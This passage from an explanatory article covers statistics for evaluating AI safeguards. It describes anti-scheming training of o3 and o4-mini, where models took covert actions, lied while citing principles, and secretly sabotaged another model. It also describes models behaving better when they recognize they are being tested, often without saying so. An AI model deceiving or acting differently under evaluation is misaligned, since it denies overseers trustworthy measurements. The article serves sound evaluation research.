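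This is *regression to the mean*. The chosen tasks failed often in the first runs partly through bad luck, which didn't recur in the later runs. The same thing happens when a company installs a safeguard after an unusually bad month. The team can still concentrate on hard tasks if it uses the first runs only to choose them and then makes fresh runs with and without the safeguard.

### Training models not to scheme

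In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published one of the larger comparisons of an AI safety intervention with its absence. The intervention was training against *scheming*, which means pretending to share the developer's goals while secretly pursuing others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) measures a simpler stand-in for scheming, *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

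They started with two models already in public use, o3 and o4-mini. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, describes the training:

1. Write a short set of principles, such as taking no covert actions and reporting conflicts to a human.
2. Show the model the principles, give it tasks, and keep the answers in which it both behaves well and reasons from the principles.
3. Train the model on those answers without showing it the principles.
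4. Reward it for good actions on similar tasks, without scoring its reasoning.

In the training tasks, the model could finish the job only by secretly breaking a rule, and the right response was to refuse and say why. Other tasks looked almost the same but had an honest solution, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

The test set had 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers built them with different methods to cover behavior such as sabotage and deliberate underperformance. The control for each trained model was the same model before training.

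| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in chats resembling real use | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The announcement doesn't give the number of runs behind these percentages, but chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference between the first two rows. Even if each of 180 environments counted as a single trial, 13% and 0.4% would be about 23 failures and one. If the true failure rates were equal, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 comparisons. The 0.4% rate itself is less certain, with a Wilson interval of 0.2% to 1.0% if it came from 1,000 independent runs. The result also comes from only two trained models, so it is much better evidence about those models than about the training method.

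People read the reasoning behind every suspected covert action and counted only cases where the model clearly intended to deceive. According to Hobbhahn, this took about six people several days, and a looser count would roughly double all the rates. The strict rule may also have favored the trained models. If training made a model less likely to state its intentions, readers would reject more of its real deceptions as ambiguous, and nobody could tell this from the final numbers.

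Some failures remained. A model sometimes ignored the principles, and sometimes cited them and lied anyway. In rare cases it invented a principle that required lying. The effect also wore off slightly. After further training on coding, which used more than 100 times as much computing power as the anti-scheming training, covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. In a harder test, the researchers first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage another model. The anti-scheming training then made sabotage, especially secret sabotage, much less common, but the researchers still found cases of it.

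The third row of the table is the most worrying because covert actions in the test environments fell by a factor of about 30, while deception in realistic chats only halved. OpenAI cautions that it measured the two differently and doesn't fully know why the second reduction was smaller. One possible reason is that the models had become better at recognizing tests.

### When the model recognizes the test

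A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested will have a lower failure rate in tests than in use. If a is the share of test runs in which it recognizes the test, then

measured failure rate = a × (rate when it recognizes the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't).

Suppose a model fails in 20% of runs when it doesn't recognize the test and never when it does. It recognizes 10% of tests, so its measured failure rate is 18%. Training that raises recognition to 60% and changes nothing else would cut the measured rate to 8%, but the failure rate in real use would still be 20%. Random assignment, pairing and larger samples don't remove this error, because the training causes the difference in recognition. With 200 runs per group, the false improvement would be highly statistically significant.

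The researchers looked for this effect in three ways. First, they counted the runs in which a model's written reasoning clearly stated that the model was being tested for something like honesty. Anti-scheming training roughly doubled the share of such runs for o3, from about 2% to about 5%. Second, they tracked this share over a long training run of a separate OpenAI model that had no safety training. It rose from 2% to 20.6%, so ordinary training can also increase this recognition.

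The third check was an experiment in which the researchers removed mentions of a test from the model's reasoning and let it continue. Hobbhahn reports that covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When the researchers inserted a mention into reasoning that had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the recognition themselves. It shows that the model's belief that it is being tested affects its behavior, although it still acted covertly in many runs where its reasoning mentioned a test.

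The models' stated recognition of tests can't explain much of the improvement. Even if o3 never acted covertly after mentioning a test, an increase in mentions from 2% to 5% would lower its rate of covert action only from 13% to about 12.6%. Recognition could explain the whole fall to 0.4% only if the trained model recognized about 97% of the tests, nearly always without saying so. That seems unlikely for o3, but the study couldn't measure unstated recognition, so it couldn't rule out a large contribution.

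Research in 2026 has made silent recognition harder to dismiss. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite AISI's tests of two versions of Claude Opus. When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had been in an evaluation, version 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and version 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of runs in which the model brought it up unasked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who looked only at the second figure would have concluded that recognition was becoming less of a problem. (A question can itself prompt the suspicion, so the first figure doesn't show what the model thought during the run.)

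*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore uses both measures and compares test runs with records from real deployments. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioral alignment tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports one case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

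Heidari and colleagues tried to detect test recognition directly from the internal activity of six openly available models. In all six, a simple detector could partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones, but its scores were almost unrelated to whether the model's answers mentioned a test, with correlations below 0.19. The models may have recognized tests without saying so, or the detector may have responded to some other difference between the two sets of prompts.

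Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its reply whenever it thought it was being tested, and to avoid mentioning the test in its reasoning. The sign gave them a known answer to check detection methods against. They tried ten simple detectors and two more elaborate methods on the model's internal activity before the sign appeared, and none predicted it reliably. The model mostly added the sign in response to obvious exam questions, which should be an easy case, so a team can't yet count on such tools to show that its safeguard's success is real.

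The evidence on how much recognition changes behavior is also mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite work on openly available reasoning models in which adding or removing mentions of a test had at most a small effect on the answers. But in *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values bias their answers, telling the models that a prompt was a test greatly reduced the bias. The paper takes this as a sign that the models had not already silently recognized the test, because if they had, telling them should have changed nothing.

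A team could add the same note to its own evaluation as a third condition. If the failure rate drops, the model probably hadn't recognized many of the tests, and its behavior depends on whether it thinks it is being watched. If the rate stays the same, either the model had already recognized the tests or its behavior doesn't depend on whether it thinks it is being watched. A drop is visible only if there are enough failures to begin with, so the team would learn little about a trained model that acts covertly in 0.4% of runs. The check could work on the realistic chats, where the rate was still 14.2%.

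## Combining few trials with prior evidence

It takes thousands of runs to detect even a halving of a 2% failure rate. For a catastrophic failure, the acceptable rate may be one in a million or lower, which no practical number of trials can establish alone. The team then has to use other evidence, such as how engineers built the safeguard and how similar ones have performed. Bayesian statistics can formally combine this evidence with the trial results, but after only ten trials the estimate may depend almost entirely on what the team believed beforehand.

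### A million years of testing

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. At that limit, if the failure rate is constant, the mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. The first failure would take an average of 1.1 million years to appear when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

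A short Bayesian calculation gives the same answer. Suppose an evaluator begins by treating every constant hazard as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another s hours is

t / (t + s).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. It would need to run for 10 billion hours without failing before its chance of failing in the next ten hours fell to one in a billion.

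Extrapolating from how quickly software improves as programmers fix its bugs is a poor shortcut, because the remaining bugs cause failures less often and so take longer to find. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalyze, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to become reliable enough, and waiting for the 23rd bug to cause a failure would take about 340,000 years.

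They allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system needs to respond only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing is enough. An emergency shutdown for an AI agent might qualify, provided someone can check each result equally fast.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also concluded in 1993 that testing can't confirm ultra-high reliability in software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites their work in a discussion of IEC 61508, an international safety standard. The standard highly recommends statistical testing for software with the strictest safety requirements, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood writes that the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically are "relatively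 modest".

### 271 million driverless miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, starts from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one could be enough to show the same for the injury rate. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths.

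Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven about that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the rate of 4 million miles a week that it gives elsewhere, the total would have passed 275 million in early July.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
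| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. The exact 95% interval around three crashes runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so even its upper limit is 85% below the benchmark. If the benchmark is fair, the mileage therefore supports a strong claim about serious crashes.

It doesn't support a similar claim about deaths. With no deaths, the upper bound would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national human rate of 1.09. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another vehicle. Waymo's crash comparisons include crashes regardless of fault, so this death counts. Even if there were no others, it would raise the bound to 1.75, and the fleet would need about 435 million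 miles to bring the bound down to the human rate. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes highways and country roads. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), the company doesn't yet have enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately.

Waymo compiled these figures itself, but they have some independent support. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million of the earlier miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports. However, Clubic notes that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), critics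 also object that ordinary traffic includes old cars, so much of the difference may come from automatic emergency braking instead of better driving.

Most of the miles came from a service already carrying passengers, so before the data existed, somebody had to judge the cars safe enough from engineering reviews, simulations and shorter tests.

### Ten clean runs and four priors

In a Bayesian analysis, such evidence goes into the prior. The usual choice for a failure probability p is a *beta prior*, written Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to

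p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1).

If p is the failure rate, the likelihood of k failures in n trials is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Multiplying this by a Beta(a, b) prior adds k and n − k to the prior's exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The prior therefore has roughly the same effect as a + b earlier trials, of which a were failures, and its mean is a/(a + b).

Suppose the agent completes ten runs without a failure. The table shows what evaluators with different priors would conclude.

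| Prior | Average p before | Average p after | 95% upper bound after | Confidence that p is at most 1%, before | Same, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 50% | 8.3% | 23.8% | 1% | 10% |
| Beta(½, ½), Jeffreys | 50% | 4.5% | 17.1% | 6% | 35% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.9% | 2.7% | 63% | 67% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The upper bounds differ by a factor of 80, although they are all based on the same ten runs. An evaluator who starts with Beta(1, 99) claims prior knowledge equivalent to about a hundred trials, so ten more make little difference. The uniform prior implies a 90% chance that the safeguard fails in more than a tenth of runs, so it is less neutral than it sounds. After 10,000 clean runs, all four upper bounds would lie between 0.02% and 0.03%, and the choice of prior would hardly matter.

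### The least favorable prior

Few people can justify a full prior distribution for p, but an assessor may be able to defend a single statement, such as "I am 50% confident that this safeguard fails in at most one run in a thousand." *Conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI) calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with that statement would give after the trials. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to tests with some failures and applies it to driverless cars.

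Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that p is at most ε. The claim under test is that p is at most b, where b is larger than ε. After n clean runs, each possible value of p has a weight equal to its prior probability times (1 − p)^n, and the confidence in the claim is the share of the total weight at or below b. The least favorable prior makes this share as small as possible:

1. The probability θ has to lie at or below ε. A clean record is least likely at the top of that range, so all of θ goes at ε.
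2. The other 1 − θ would support the claim if it lay between ε and b, so it goes above b. Clean runs reduce its weight least if it is only just above b.

The lowest possible confidence is therefore

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

With θ = 50%, ε = 0.001 and b = 0.01, ten clean runs raise the confidence that p is at most 0.01 from 50% to only 52%, and a hundred raise it to 71%.

| Prior confidence that p is at most 0.001 | Confidence that p is at most 0.01, after 10 clean runs | After 100 clean runs | Clean runs needed for 95% |
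|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 22% | 569 |
| 50% | 52% | 71% | 326 |
| 90% | 91% | 96% | 83 |

CBI can require more or fewer clean runs than the usual 95% confidence bound, which uses no prior and takes 299, although the two kinds of 95% don't mean the same thing. In the driverless-car example, Zhao and colleagues start from a goal of a death rate one hundredth of that for human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts only 10% confident needs 476 million. No amount of driving without a death supports a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has asserted nothing about rates below it.

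A failure reduces confidence much more under CBI than under an ordinary prior. After a failure, the least favorable prior puts θ at the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, where a failure is least likely. If that rate is zero, one failure reduces the confidence to zero. If the assessor can justify a minimum rate of one failure in 10,000 runs, one failure in a hundred runs still reduces the confidence from 50% to 3%. For driverless cars with one death, Zhao and colleagues calculate that supporting a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles would take 3.88 billion miles under CBI with 90% prior confidence, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior.

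CBI can also handle updates, which matter for AI systems because developers change them often. Suppose version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% confident that version B is no worse. Version B then needs another 19 million miles without a death to support the same claim. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, which is more than version A needed from scratch. B can need more miles than A because the assessor started with 90% confidence that A met its safety goal but made no such statement about B. If the assessor can make such a statement about B, the analysis should include it.

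The least favorable prior also depends on the question. After ten clean runs with 50% prior confidence, the prior that is worst for the 1% claim gives an expected failure rate of 0.5%. That is not a cautious estimate, because another prior that fits the same 50% confidence gives 2.7%. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing the worst-case prior for one question to answer another leads to unjustified optimism.

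### Where the 50% comes from

The most obvious objection to CBI is that someone has to supply θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest finding what share of similar systems that passed similar checks proved sound after long use, then lowering that figure somewhat out of caution. They also expect driverless cars to have simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods.

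AI safeguards rarely have such a record. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security firm's research group, reviewed nine public disclosures about leading AI models. Only one of the harm rates in them was reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. It would be hard to derive a defensible θ from those disclosures, and a developer who wants to release a model has an obvious motive to choose a high one. The assessor also must not base θ on the same ten runs that later update it.

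A team can avoid choosing θ by solving for it instead and reporting how confident a reader must already have been to reach a given conclusion. Ten clean runs contribute little, since they justify 95% confidence that p is at most 0.01 only for a reader who was already at least 94.6% confident that p was at most 0.001. With a hundred clean runs, the required prior confidence falls to 88.5%.

The other objection is that the worst case is too pessimistic. It assumes that a safeguard fails either exactly 0.1% of the time or very slightly more than 1% of the time, which nobody believes. Suppose the assessor's other 50% is spread evenly over all rates from 0.1% to 100%. Ten clean runs then raise confidence in the 1% claim to 92%, rather than the worst case's 52%, because they rule out most of the high failure rates. Both results are compatible with the same 50% statement, so the gap between them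 is a fair measure of how much the assessor left unspecified.

The assessor can remedy this by specifying more of the prior, if there is evidence to support it. For example, safeguards of this type may either work or fail badly, in which case the assessor may be able to defend giving only a 10% chance to failure rates between 0.1% and 10%, and 40% to anything higher. The lowest possible confidence is then 68% after ten runs without a failure and 93% after a hundred. This seems a better compromise than relying on a single vague statement or specifying a complete prior distribution that is hard to believe.

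### What a clean benchmark is worth

Kaur's main argument concerns how far a result should change someone's belief, which avoids most of the trouble over priors. The measure is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. Kaur calls the largest change that one result can produce with a given testing budget the *evidential ceiling*.

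Suppose an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%. For a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a public test set called AdvBench, the likelihood ratio is

(0.999/0.9995)^520 = 0.77.

Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower their confidence in the higher one from 50% to 44% after this clean result. If both rates were ten times as high, the same result would be good evidence for the lower one.

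| Rates compared | Likelihood ratio for 520 clean prompts | Belief in the higher rate, starting from 50% | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 0.997 | 49.9% | 460,514 |

How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad each kind of error would be. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe start out even, those odds must fall a hundredfold to justify release. That takes 915 clean prompts for the first row and 92,097 for the third.

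Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent prompts. Under that limit, even a clean result cannot halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur recommends that evaluators in such cases stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. The limit is debatable. Davidov and colleagues sampled far more responses, but they used only about 100,000 prompts, and repeated answers to one prompt give little evidence about other prompts.

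### Two points and 520 prompts

The result depends heavily on which two failure rates are compared. The 520 clean prompts barely distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%, multiplying the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, but they reduce the odds of 1%, compared with 0.05%, by a factor of more than 140. A reader who saw only the 0.77 might wrongly conclude that the test was worthless.

For rare failures, though, Kaur's conclusion depends little on the lower rate. Even if the acceptable model never failed, the likelihood ratio for 0.1% would only fall from 0.77 to 0.59. The calculation is the same as in CBI, where the two points are the least favorable prior. With rates of 1% and 0.1%, ten clean runs multiply the odds of the higher rate by 0.91, so 50% confidence in the lower rate rises only to 52%.

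Kaur claims that, at a failure rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. At that rate, both results are evidence for a lower rate, because a model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts. Kaur notes this later, and estimates that a single failure becomes evidence for a higher rate below about 0.27%. The comparison is between evidence of safety and evidence of danger only below that point.

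Independence is the weakest premise, because benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template. If the prompts come in families of 25 with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The likelihood ratio in the first row of the table then weakens from 0.07 to about 0.46, though Kaur warns that this substitution is only approximate. The evidence could be far weaker still if the model realizes that it is being tested and decides to behave, because that one decision would determine all 520 answers and make the benchmark close to a single trial.

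Even the number of trials can be unclear. Kaur cites a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 in which the model gave a response judged worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the share of prompts is 0.3% to 3.1%. But the rate that matters in deployment is the rate per response, because users receive responses. That rate can't be calculated, because Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad.

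The prompts must also resemble real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the user queries. However, most of those queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks might still resemble what attackers send.

A test that better distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones can provide more evidence than a larger test. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would succeed in 90% of campaigns against an unsafe model and 10% against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts provide when comparing failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the attackers would also succeed in 85% of campaigns against acceptable models, a failed campaign divides the odds by only 1.5.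 Kaur invented these percentages as illustrations. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the attackers send, and a second trial means starting again with different people or a fresh random seed.

This approach avoids the huge sample sizes by testing whether a determined attacker can break a model, rather than how often the model fails in ordinary use. It also requires knowing how often the attackers succeed. A developer can measure that by giving them models with a known weakness, but testing only a handful leaves the usual small-sample uncertainty. If the attackers break ten out of ten, their true success rate could still be as low as 74%, and a failed campaign would then divide the odds by about 3.5 instead of nine.
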